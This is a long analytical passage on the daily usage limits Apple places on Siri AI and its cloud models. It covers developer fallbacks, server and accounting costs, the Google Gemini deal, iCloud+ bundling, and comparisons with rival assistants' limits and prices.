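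The warnings have not worked reliably. *What signal should drive fallback for PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel?* reports that a developer was cut off after 786 requests in one day on a beta of macOS 27, and after about 1,000 in a later test. The developer's quota readings stayed normal even during a block. The same thing happened to another developer in October on the finished macOS 27.0.1, after roughly 450 requests. That developer could use the service again the next morning.

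If the allowance falls to five and Apple has not fixed the readings, ordinary users will press a button that looks available and get an error. The October developer's app no longer relies on the readings. It waits for the error and then switches to the on-device model.

#### Falling back to the device

Developers can move a request from one model to the other by changing one line of code, and most of an app's instructions carry over. Apple's documentation recommends switching when there is no internet connection. It doesn't recommend this for the daily limit, where it mainly covers the message and the upgrade button, but switching works in both cases.

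The on-device model's answers may be worse, however. The server model can handle about 32,000 tokens at a time, or roughly 24,000 English words, including its answer. Apple says the on-device model can handle about 4,000 tokens, or 3,000 words, and WWDC Notes reports that newer devices can handle twice that. The server model can also work through a problem before it answers, which the on-device model can't.

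An app that suggests a title for a diary entry could switch models without anyone noticing. But if an app that summarises a 40-page contract switched, it would have to split the contract into pieces, summarise each one and combine the results. It might then miss a clause on page 3 that changes the meaning of one on page 38, so it may be better for the app to tell the user to wait until tomorrow.

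Developers can also use another company's model. WWDC Notes' *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* lists support for third-party and open-source models in the same set of tools. In *Guidance Around PCC*, a discussion on Apple's forum, iOS engineer Divya Ravi recommended that apps try the on-device model first, use PCC only for work that needs it, and keep an outside provider ready for the rest. This is sound advice, although developers who use an outside provider have to pay for it and explain to users where their data goes.

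### Is the free model worth depending on?

The offer removes the risk that a small developer's app will become too popular to afford. Suppose a student releases a free app that turns photographs of handwritten recipes into neat text, and it becomes popular. With a rented model, the student pays for every recipe, and a week of heavy use could cost more than the app has ever earned. With PCC, the student pays nothing, and the recipes also get Apple's privacy protections.

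But the student can't promise that the app will work, because that depends on the user's iCloud+ plan and on how much of the allowance other apps have used since midnight. Sharing the allowance also rewards wasteful use, because an app that prepares summaries overnight in case the user wants them gets its tokens before an app that waits for a request.

The limits are a harder problem for apps that charge a subscription. A customer who already pays $5 a month for a study app and reaches the limit would see a button to pay Apple as well. Apple has published no way for the developer to buy more requests for the customer.

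The leaked figures would also rule out some apps. The programmer who ran into the limit on the macOS beta was considering making quizzes from imported documents, which would take a few hundred requests per batch. An Apple employee suggested using fewer than 200 longer requests instead. If the base is five tokens a day, even the 12 TB plan would allow at most 100 a day.

Gruber concluded in June that PCC was, for this year at least, mainly for Apple's own use in Siri AI. An allowance of five tokens would support that conclusion. It is enough for an app that needs a powerful model once or twice a day, such as one that summarises a long report, if the app has a fallback for when the tokens run out. A developer whose main feature needs a server throughout the day would do better to pay for one.

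## Why does Apple limit use and sell more of it through iCloud+?

Apple writes that it limits these features "to ensure a high-quality, reliable experience for everyone". It has not published what a Siri request costs or how many its servers can handle, so outsiders can only judge that explanation by its financial statements and what its executives tell investors. Server time is expensive, but these sources suggest that Apple also limits use because it wants more people to pay for iCloud+.

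### The capacity problem

Requests that stay on the phone cost Apple almost nothing, but each request to a server takes up part of an expensive, scarce chip until the model finishes its answer. One task may need two or three server requests.

Suppose a group of servers can answer 100 requests a second, and 120 a second arrive for ten minutes after a big football match. By the end, 12,000 requests are waiting, and a new one takes two minutes to reach the front of the queue, which is longer than most people would wait to find out when the next train leaves. If arrivals then drop to 90 a second, the queue takes another 20 minutes to clear.

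A daily limit is cheaper for Apple than buying enough servers for the busiest ten minutes, because many of those servers would stand idle at night. The limit reduces the servers' total work, mostly by restricting the heaviest users.

Those users could cost Apple a lot. If each server request cost half a cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, someone who used all 320 requests that iOS 27.2 reportedly allows each day would cost about $48 a month. With the limit of 20 a day reported for iOS 27.3, a free user could cost at most $3 a month on one device. The true cost per request could be several times higher or lower, but the new maximum would still be a sixteenth of the old one.

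A daily limit is a crude way to manage peak demand, though, because it counts twenty questions asked at three in the morning, when servers are mostly idle, the same as twenty asked at the busiest time of day. Apple could fix this by loosening the limit when demand is low, which its terms allow.

Apple can also avoid server costs by doing more of the processing on the device. On a call in July, Tim Cook, then its chief executive, called this "sort of a competitive weapon" (Fortune, 2026). But larger models need more memory in each device, and memory prices are rising. On the same call, Cook described the rise as a "100-year flood". Apple pays for that memory once per device, however many questions the owner later asks.

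### What Apple spends on servers

Apple spends little on buildings and equipment for a company of its size. Its *Q3 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US financial regulator, lists property, plant and equipment worth $51.4 billion in June 2026, up from $49.8 billion nine months earlier. Apple spent $6.8 billion on these assets over those nine months, down from $9.5 billion in the same period a year earlier.

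Evans (2026), in *Apple Q4 financials*, gives Apple's cash from operations as $145.1 billion for the financial year that ended in September, and quotes the analyst Neil Cybart's figure of $136 billion for what remained after capital spending. Apple's capital spending for the year was therefore probably about $9 billion. That also covers shops, offices and factory tools, and Apple does not give a separate figure for AI servers. Cybart calculated that Apple had more cash left over than Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon combined.

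Apple rents some of its servers, and rent is not capital spending, so these figures don't show that Siri AI is cheap to run. When an analyst asked on the July earnings call whether Siri AI would force Apple to invest more heavily, Cook replied that Apple used a mix of its own data centres and other companies' clouds, and that it was spending "quite a bit more" on AI (transcript in Snell, 2026, *One last time, this is Tim*). He added that some of this money appeared outside operating expenses in the accounts. Operating expenses for the quarter were $19.1 billion, up 23% from a year earlier, mainly because of research and development.

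Apple also assembles AI servers at a plant in Houston, but it has not published how many it makes or how many requests they can handle.

*He admit it!* (Snell, 2026) quotes a more specific explanation that Kevan Parekh, Apple's finance chief, gave in November. He said the cloud costs of Siri AI will count as a cost of the services business. To match those costs, Apple will hold back part of the revenue from each device it sells and recognise it gradually over the device's life, as it already does for Maps, the older Siri and free iCloud storage.

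In accounting terms, the price of a new iPhone includes some Siri AI use. Apple has not published how much of the price covers it. Suppose Apple set aside $20 from each phone to cover four years, or $5 a year. At half a cent per request, that would pay for 1,000 requests a year, or fewer than three a day. Someone who made 20 requests every day would cost Apple $36.50 a year. Apple could still break even if most owners made very few requests, but it would have good reason to limit how many the others could make.

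### The agreement with Google

Apple's models also depend on a deal with Google. In a joint statement on 12 January 2026 (Google, 2026), the companies announced a "multi-year collaboration" under which Apple would base its next models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple had concluded that Google offered "the most capable foundation" for its models. They would run on Apple's devices and in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple extended to Google's data centres in June.

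The statement gives no price, and Daring Fireball (2026) noted that Apple declined to discuss the terms. The Express Tribune's *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models* cites earlier reports that Apple could pay around $1 billion a year, an estimate that neither company has confirmed.

A billion dollars is about 0.2% of Apple's yearly revenue. To raise that much from iCloud+ in a year, Apple would need about 42 million people to move from the 50 GB plan to the 200 GB plan, each paying $2 more a month.

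Whether limits save Apple money depends more on how it pays Google than on how much. If Apple pays a fixed yearly fee, limiting people's questions doesn't reduce it. If it pays for server time, every request that runs in Google's data centres adds to the bill. Apple presumably pays something for the machines that run AFM Cloud Pro there, but it isn't clear whether the reported billion includes this. The expense of those machines may be why Cloud Pro is the only model in Shortcuts with no free allowance.

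### What Apple hopes to earn

On the July call, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked Cook whether Apple could recover some of its computing costs through iCloud+. According to Snell's transcript, Cook said it was too early to claim "a complete plan", but he expected that some people would want to use Siri AI a lot and that Apple would offer them "some kind of upgrade possibilities" on iCloud+. When another analyst returned to the subject, Cook called the balance between the costs and the upgrades "a bit uncertain".

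Bloomberg's Mark Gurman responded that the plan "isn't new", since Apple had mentioned it in June, and added that the 2 TB plans had higher limits. MacRumors pointed out in *2TB iCloud+ Plan to Feature Another Key Benefit With iOS 27* that Apple had not confirmed the higher limits. Gurman was right about the 2 TB plan, but the increase starts with the 200 GB plan.

Apple has good reasons to want more subscribers. Its services business, which includes iCloud+, the App Store and Apple Music, brought in $31.6 billion in the quarter to September. That was 27.6% of Apple's revenue and 9.8% more than a year earlier (Voorhees, 2026, *Apple Reports Q4 2026 Revenue of $114.5 Billion*). Apple (2026) called services revenue an all-time high. Snell noted that its growth was the slowest in three years and gave exchange rates as a major reason.

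Services are much more profitable than devices. In the June quarter, Apple kept 75.6% of services revenue after direct costs, compared with 40.1% for products. Memory costs are now reducing the profit on devices. Apple's overall margin fell from 50.1% in the June quarter to 47.9% in the September quarter, and Parekh forecast 45% to 46% for the December quarter.

Extra Siri requests could noticeably raise services revenue, but only if very many people pay for them. Adding one percentage point to services revenue growth takes about $290 million a quarter, or the payments from 32 million new subscribers to the 200 GB plan. But Apple has more than 2.5 billion devices in use and over 1.5 billion paid subscriptions across its services and the apps it sells.

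Before iOS 27 came out, MacRumors reported that Amit Daryanani, an investment analyst at Evercore ISI, had called the limits a potential "monetization lever". Daryanani also thought Apple might add more AI features to iCloud+ or Apple One.

### Why sell AI together with storage?

By adding the extra requests to iCloud+ instead of selling a separate Siri AI plan, Apple reaches people who already pay for storage. They don't have to decide whether an assistant that Apple still labels a beta is worth its own subscription. They are also less likely to cancel iCloud+ than a separate AI plan, because leaving may mean moving years of photos to another service.

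A bundle can also earn more than separate products when customers value the products differently. Suppose Priya would pay $3 a month for storage and $1 for extra Siri requests, while Tom would pay $1 for storage and $3 for the requests. If Apple charges $3 for each product, Priya buys the storage, Tom buys the requests, and Apple earns $6. If Apple sells the two together for $4, both customers buy the bundle and Apple earns $8.

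Another hypothetical customer, Lena, would pay $3 for extra requests but has no use for iCloud storage because she keeps all her photos with another company. She would have bought the separate product, but she won't pay $4 for the bundle, so she gets no extra requests and Apple gets no money from her.

At Apple's actual prices, people like Lena lose little on the cheapest eligible plan, because it costs $2.99 a month and a separate AI plan might not cost much less. They lose more if they want more AI, because Apple prices the larger plans by storage. Someone with poor eyesight who uses Siri all day but stores only 10 GB would have to pay $9.99 a month for up to five times the free allowance. A photographer who buys the same plan to store 1.5 TB of pictures gets the same increase and may never use it.

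That is an odd way to share out scarce server time, but people who already need the storage get the higher limit without another bill, and families can share it. Apple could keep the existing plans as they are and also sell extra requests separately, which would give Lena an option.

### Saving server time or selling subscriptions?

Velasco wrote in November that Apple was "looking to cash in" on Siri AI. Apple says it limits use to keep the service reliable. Both explanations can be true, since charging for heavy use reduces it and brings in money. The disagreement is mainly about whether Apple set the free allowance as high as its servers could reasonably handle or low enough to make people upgrade.

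Some evidence supports Apple's explanation. Apple plans to limit Siri AI even in the 30 countries where it doesn't sell a higher allowance, so selling plans can't be the reason for the limits there. AppleInsider stressed that the reported cuts also affect paying customers. If Apple only wanted to push free users into subscribing, it could have left subscribers at 320 requests a day, although lower paid limits also give subscribers a reason to buy a bigger plan.

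The size and timing of the reported cut suggest a sales motive. A limit of 320 was already enough to stop automated abuse. If the leaks are right, Apple is lowering it to 20 in the same update that introduces the paid increase. A need to save server time could explain the timing, because Apple added languages in October and more people can now use Siri AI. But it doesn't explain why customers on the 50 GB plan get nothing extra, or why the increases follow the sizes of the storage plans.

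Cost is probably the reason a limit exists at all, and the desire to sell iCloud+ probably shaped the plans. The low free allowance could come from either. Evidence of the following kinds would help to settle it:

| What to look for | If Apple mainly needs to save server time | If Apple mainly wants to sell subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Free allowance as servers become cheaper | Rises | Stays low |
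| Limits at quiet hours | Looser | The same |
| People who reach the limit | A few very heavy users | Many ordinary users |
| Free allowance where Apple sells no increase | As low as elsewhere | Higher |
| Extra requests without storage | Apple offers them | Apple keeps them in iCloud+ |

The number of people who reach the limit would be the most useful evidence, but only Apple has it. Once iOS 27.3 is out, outsiders could gather some other evidence by comparing how many questions users get at 3 a.m. and at 8 p.m., or in London and New York. A difference between the two cities may be hard to interpret, because Britain's general pool of tokens could be larger for reasons unrelated to sales.

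Apple's next results, due early in 2027, may also give a rough idea of what Siri AI costs to run, because they will include its first full quarter. If it is very expensive, the profit margin on services should fall. But that margin also depends on the mix of services people buy. It fell by 1.1 percentage points in the June quarter, before Siri AI came out, and Apple attributed that to the mix.

### Did Apple restrict a feature people had already paid for?

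Siri AI helped sell this year's devices. On 2 November, two weeks before Apple published its table of limits, its new chief executive, John Ternus, included "the all-new Siri AI" in the holiday line-up with the new iPhones and Macs. People who bought an iPhone partly for the assistant may feel that Apple is now taking some of it back. TechRadar's *Apple just confirmed Siri AI will have usage limits* called Siri AI "a remarkably good life assistant" but warned that a limit could seriously reduce its usefulness.

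In Apple's defence, it announced the daily limits and higher iCloud+ allowances in June, three months before releasing the finished software, so customers had notice that they might have to pay for heavy use. According to 9to5Mac, Apple repeated the warning at its September event.

The June notice gave Siri users little warning, though. iClarified's *Apple Confirms Siri AI Will Have Daily Usage Limits* (2026) pointed out that Apple first explicitly included Siri AI in the September documents. Someone who bought an iPhone 17 in July therefore had little reason to expect a limit on questions, while someone who ordered an iPhone 18 Pro after the September event had a better chance of finding out.

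Neither buyer could have known how low the limit would be. Viticci quotes Apple's statement that Siri AI is free on supported devices. That is true whether the allowance is 320 requests or 20, but someone who uses the assistant all day would find it much less useful with 20. The complaint is a little stronger because Apple's accounting treats part of a device's price as payment for Siri AI.

The $250 million settlement has no bearing on this, because it concerned Siri's late arrival.

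Apple could answer most of the complaint by letting people who bought a device before the November announcement keep the old allowance for a year or two. This would cost Apple little if, as seems likely, hardly any of them ever came close to 320 requests a day. Apple has not announced such an exception.

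## How do Apple's limits compare with those of other AI assistants?

Other companies also limit use of their assistants and charge for more, and most are as vague as Apple about the limits. Apple's cheapest upgrade costs less than theirs, but its reported free allowance looks small compared with that of ChatGPT, which has no fixed limit on ordinary text questions.

The table compares Siri AI with six rivals in late 2026, using monthly US prices. It relies mainly on the companies' own pages: OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, Google's *Get more out of Gemini*, Anthropic's plan comparison for its assistant Claude, Microsoft's *Introduction to AI credits and limits* (2026), Amazon's Alexa+ guide (2026), and Samsung's *Galaxy S26 AI experience*. The ChatGPT price comes from Toolradar's *ChatGPT Pricing 2026* (2026). Engadget's *Alexa+ is now available nationwide, with a free text-based version*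 gives the price of Prime, Amazon's delivery and video membership. The figure for free Copilot credits comes from Office Watch. The dated figures may have changed.

| Assistant | What is free | Unit counted | When it resets | Number published? | Cheapest paid step | What else it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI | Everyday requests, plus a daily allowance of advanced ones | Server requests, according to the beta | Midnight | No, only multiples | 200 GB iCloud+, $2.99 | Storage |
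| ChatGPT | Everyday text messages, plus some images, files and data analysis | Uses of each tool; hours for voice | At a time shown on reaching the limit | Only for voice | Go, $8 | Longer memory |
| Gemini | Chat, images and research reports up to a standard limit | Computing used | Every 5 hours, up to a weekly limit | No, only multiples | AI Plus, $4.99 | 400 GB of storage, video generation |
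| Claude | Chat with the smaller models up to a limit | Work done | Every 5 hours, with a weekly limit | No, only multiples | Pro, $20 at launch in 2023 | Stronger models, coding tools |
| Copilot | 15 credits a month (2025) | Credits, or uses of a feature | Monthly for credits | Mostly in words | Microsoft 365 Personal, $9.99 in 2025 | Word, Excel and other Office apps |
| Alexa+ | Text chat, "limited based on use" | Not stated; unlimited if paid | Not stated | No | Prime, $15 | Delivery, films, music |
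| Galaxy AI | Samsung's basic features | Type of feature, not amount of use | – | – | Possible fees for enhanced features | – |

### Fixed counts

A fixed number is the easiest limit to understand, and OpenAI (2026) publishes one for spoken conversations with ChatGPT. The Go and Plus plans allow up to three hours a day, the $100 Pro plan allows up to 15, and the $200 Pro plan has no limit.

Microsoft's credits used to be nearly as simple. Subscribers got 60 a month and spent one each time they used an AI feature, according to Neowin's *Microsoft boosts AI usage limits for Personal and Family 365 subscribers*. Microsoft has since raised the limits and now describes most of them as "standard", "more", "extensive" or "highest" usage, so customers can't tell how much more a higher plan gives them.

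Google also used to publish numerical daily limits for Gemini. AI Plus subscribers could send its strongest model up to 30 prompts a day, AI Pro subscribers 100 and AI Ultra subscribers 500. Free users could make up to 20 images a day.

The weakness of counting prompts is that it treats very different jobs alike. Asking Gemini to shorten a sentence used one prompt, as did asking it about a long report. Google therefore needed separate limits for its most demanding tools. Free users got only five reports a month from Deep Research, which can read hundreds of sources to answer one question.

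### Budgets that depend on the work

On 17 May 2026, Google replaced those counts with a limit on how much computing a person can use. How fast they reach it depends on the complexity of the prompts, the features used and the length of the chat. This limit resets every five hours until the person reaches a weekly limit.

Claude works in much the same way. Anthropic calls the allowance a "conversation budget", and the choice of model, the length of the chat and the size of any files all affect it. Length matters because a model normally reprocesses the earlier conversation before each reply, so the twentieth question in a long chat takes more computing than the same question in a new one. Someone who changes the subject can use less of the allowance by starting a new chat.

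This is fairer to people who ask short questions, but nobody can predict how many questions the budget will cover. Anthropic's *About Free Claude Usage*, from late 2025, says the number of free messages also varies with demand. Apple reserves the right to make similar adjustments to Siri's limits.

The assistants also reset their limits on different schedules. Siri's allowance resets daily at midnight, so someone who uses it up at 10 a.m. waits 14 hours. A Gemini user who runs out at the same time waits at most five hours, unless they have also reached the weekly limit, which could mean a wait of several days.

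### Access bundled with another subscription

Amazon doesn't limit how much Prime members can use Alexa+. A whole household can use it on Alexa devices, in the app and on the website. Prime costs about $15 a month and Alexa+ alone costs $19.99, so hardly anyone has a reason to buy it separately. GeekWire suggested that the separate price mainly shows Prime members what their free benefit is worth.

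Microsoft includes Copilot in the same subscription as Word and Excel, but only the subscription's owner gets the AI benefits. Other members of a Family plan get only what Microsoft gives free accounts. Apple's reported family pool is more generous in this respect because every member can use it.

Samsung includes its basic AI features in the price of the phone. It used to promise, in a footnote, to keep them free only "through 2025". According to Android Authority, Samsung changed the footnote early in 2026, so the basic features now stay free with no end date, though future "enhanced" ones may cost money. Samsung is also building a private cloud for Galaxy AI and, according to Gizchina, will then have to decide how much to disclose about its own limits.

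### Where Apple fits

Like Amazon with Alexa+, Apple bundles extra Siri requests with a subscription that people buy for another reason. But Apple still limits how many requests iCloud+ subscribers get.

If the leaks are right, Apple's system falls between a fixed count of requests and a computing budget, because longer tasks use more access tokens but a large server request uses no more than a small one. The planned refund for light requests would bring it closer to Google's system. Google and Anthropic can measure the work and deduct it directly from the customer's account, which Apple's privacy design makes difficult.

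Like OpenAI, Apple leaves "everyday" use unlimited, but Apple's term covers much less, mostly things Siri could do ten years ago. In August, OpenAI dropped its limits on text-only chats for free and Go accounts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*. Users of those accounts can therefore ask ChatGPT where to see the next solar eclipse without using up a fixed allowance, though safeguards against abuse still apply. The same question to Siri is probably an advanced request.

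ChatGPT's free users may see ads, which OpenAI presents as a way to keep the service free or cheap. That approach would be awkward for Apple because ads earn the most when they relate to what someone is asking about, and Apple promises not to learn what its users ask.

OpenAI has also begun to let some Plus and Pro subscribers use their ChatGPT allowance in other companies' apps, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). This resembles Apple's arrangement for apps, but OpenAI's subscribers can also set a maximum for each app, a useful option that Apple's published material doesn't describe.

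Apple is also reportedly lowering Siri's free limit from 320 to 20, according to Chawake and others, while several rivals are offering more. In October, OpenAI doubled the allowance for its work and coding tools on some of its most expensive plans. Google cut the price of AI Plus to $4.99 this year and raised its storage to 400 GB, as 9to5Google reported. But OpenAI and Google began with tight limits and have had years to adjust them, while almost nobody noticed Apple's original limit.

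### Google's plans, the closest comparison

Google is the only other company in the table whose plans combine more storage with higher AI limits. Like Apple, it describes those limits in relative terms. People without a plan get "standard limits", AI Plus gives twice as much, and AI Pro gives four times as much. Google doesn't publish the standard limit either, so Hackett's "Bezos chart" criticism would also apply to Google's limits.

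Apple's cheapest plan with a higher Siri AI limit costs $2.99, while Google's cheapest plan with a higher Gemini limit costs $4.99. Google also sells 100 GB and 200 GB plans, but neither raises the Gemini limit.

Apple and Google both charge $9.99 a month for 2 TB of storage. Gizbot reported in June that Google had renamed its 2 TB plan AI Plus, which doubles the free Gemini limit. Apple's 2 TB plan gives up to five times the free Siri limit. At the top end, Google's AI Ultra costs $99.99 a month and gives 20 times the free limit, or five times as much as AI Pro, with 20 TB of storage. Apple advertises up to 20 times its free limit for $59.99 a month, with 12 TB.

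Apple looks cheaper at each of these points, but how much a plan provides depends on the free allowance as well as the multiple. If Google's free limit covered 40 short web questions a day, AI Plus would cover 80, while Apple's 2 TB plan would cover about 50 based on the leaked figures, despite its higher multiple. The figure of 40 is hypothetical, and the real comparison could go either way.

Google's larger plans also include stronger models. Plus subscribers get Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Pro subscribers also get the stronger Neon, and Ultra adds Carbon. Apple sells more use of the same Siri, and the only model it reserves for subscribers is AFM Cloud Pro in Shortcuts. Google's AI Pro also comes with a cheaper version of YouTube Premium and a home-camera service, so part of its $19.99 price pays for things unrelated to the assistant.

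Google's system is better than Apple's for people who run out only occasionally, because they can buy AI credits to extend their limit. An iCloud+ customer who needs ten more questions one day has to move to a bigger plan and pay for a month of storage.

### Why the raw numbers mislead

The 30 prompts that Google used to give AI Plus subscribers covered about three times as many questions as Apple's reported 20 tokens. A question like the one about the bookshop reportedly uses two tokens, so 20 tokens cover about ten such questions. With Gemini, the search and the answer together used one prompt, so 30 prompts covered 30 questions.

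A chatbot message can also accomplish far more than a Siri request such as a question about a bookshop. One message to Gemini can start a research report that takes many minutes, and a message to Claude on a paid plan can start a long programming task. However, Siri's timers and dictated texts don't count toward Apple's limit, while even a short message to Claude always uses some of the budget.

The fairest way to compare the assistants would be to give each one the same day's work, such as ten web questions, two summaries of long documents and three pictures, and record which ones reached their limits. Even then, someone who makes pictures all day could reasonably choose a different assistant from someone who mostly asks about train times.

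### Are Apple's models worth limiting?

Viticci expected limits but found it odd that Apple would ration models he considers "quite bad" compared with every other frontier model. He joked that people might one day beg John Ternus to reset their Siri allowance, as they do with OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux.

He links to a ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models. The ranking is a reasonable guide to the leading models, but there seems to be no independent score for AFM Cloud or AFM Cloud Pro. Outsiders can reach these models only through Apple's devices and apps, which makes them hard to test under the same conditions as other models. Apple's own results compare the new models only with its models from 2025. Human graders preferred AFM Cloud's text answers 64.7% of the time and those of the older model, which few people admired, 8.7% of the time.

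The known origins of Apple's models give Viticci's view some support. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes them as distilled from Gemini models, which means Apple trained them partly on the larger models' output. Apple hasn't named the Gemini models it used. MacStories guessed in June that AFM Cloud was based on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Cloud Pro on Gemini 3.5 Flash, both from the lighter and cheaper end of Google's range. Google has since moved on to Gemini 4. If the guess is right, Apple's models are probably well behind the best, as Viticci thinks.

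But most people don't get any company's best models for free. ChatGPT's free users get Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's current models, and Claude's free users get neither Opus nor Fable, its two strongest. It's therefore fairer to compare a free Siri request with a free ChatGPT message. Siri may well be worse there too, but by less than the ranking suggests. Viticci's point is stronger against the larger iCloud+ plans, because someone who pays $29.99 a month for Siri could get a much better model from OpenAI for $20.

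Siri can still do things on an iPhone that those models can't. For example, a more intelligent chatbot can't start on the text to Mark about Annika's party without access to the user's messages.

That advantage is shrinking. Since 27 October, people on every ChatGPT plan have been able to connect it to their iCloud Mail and Calendar, so it can find an old hotel email or move an appointment. Unlike Siri, it still can't search their text messages or use what's on the iPhone's screen. Android is more open to this kind of access. Google's older list of Gemini limits included "screen automation", in which the assistant operates apps for the user, with five requests a day for free users.

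An iPhone owner can ask ChatGPT about general topics such as eclipses and save Siri's tokens for questions about their own messages and photos. They would give up some privacy, because OpenAI keeps conversations under the user's account, while Apple promises to keep nothing. They would also have to remember which assistant to ask, and Apple rebuilt Siri in large part to spare people that trouble.
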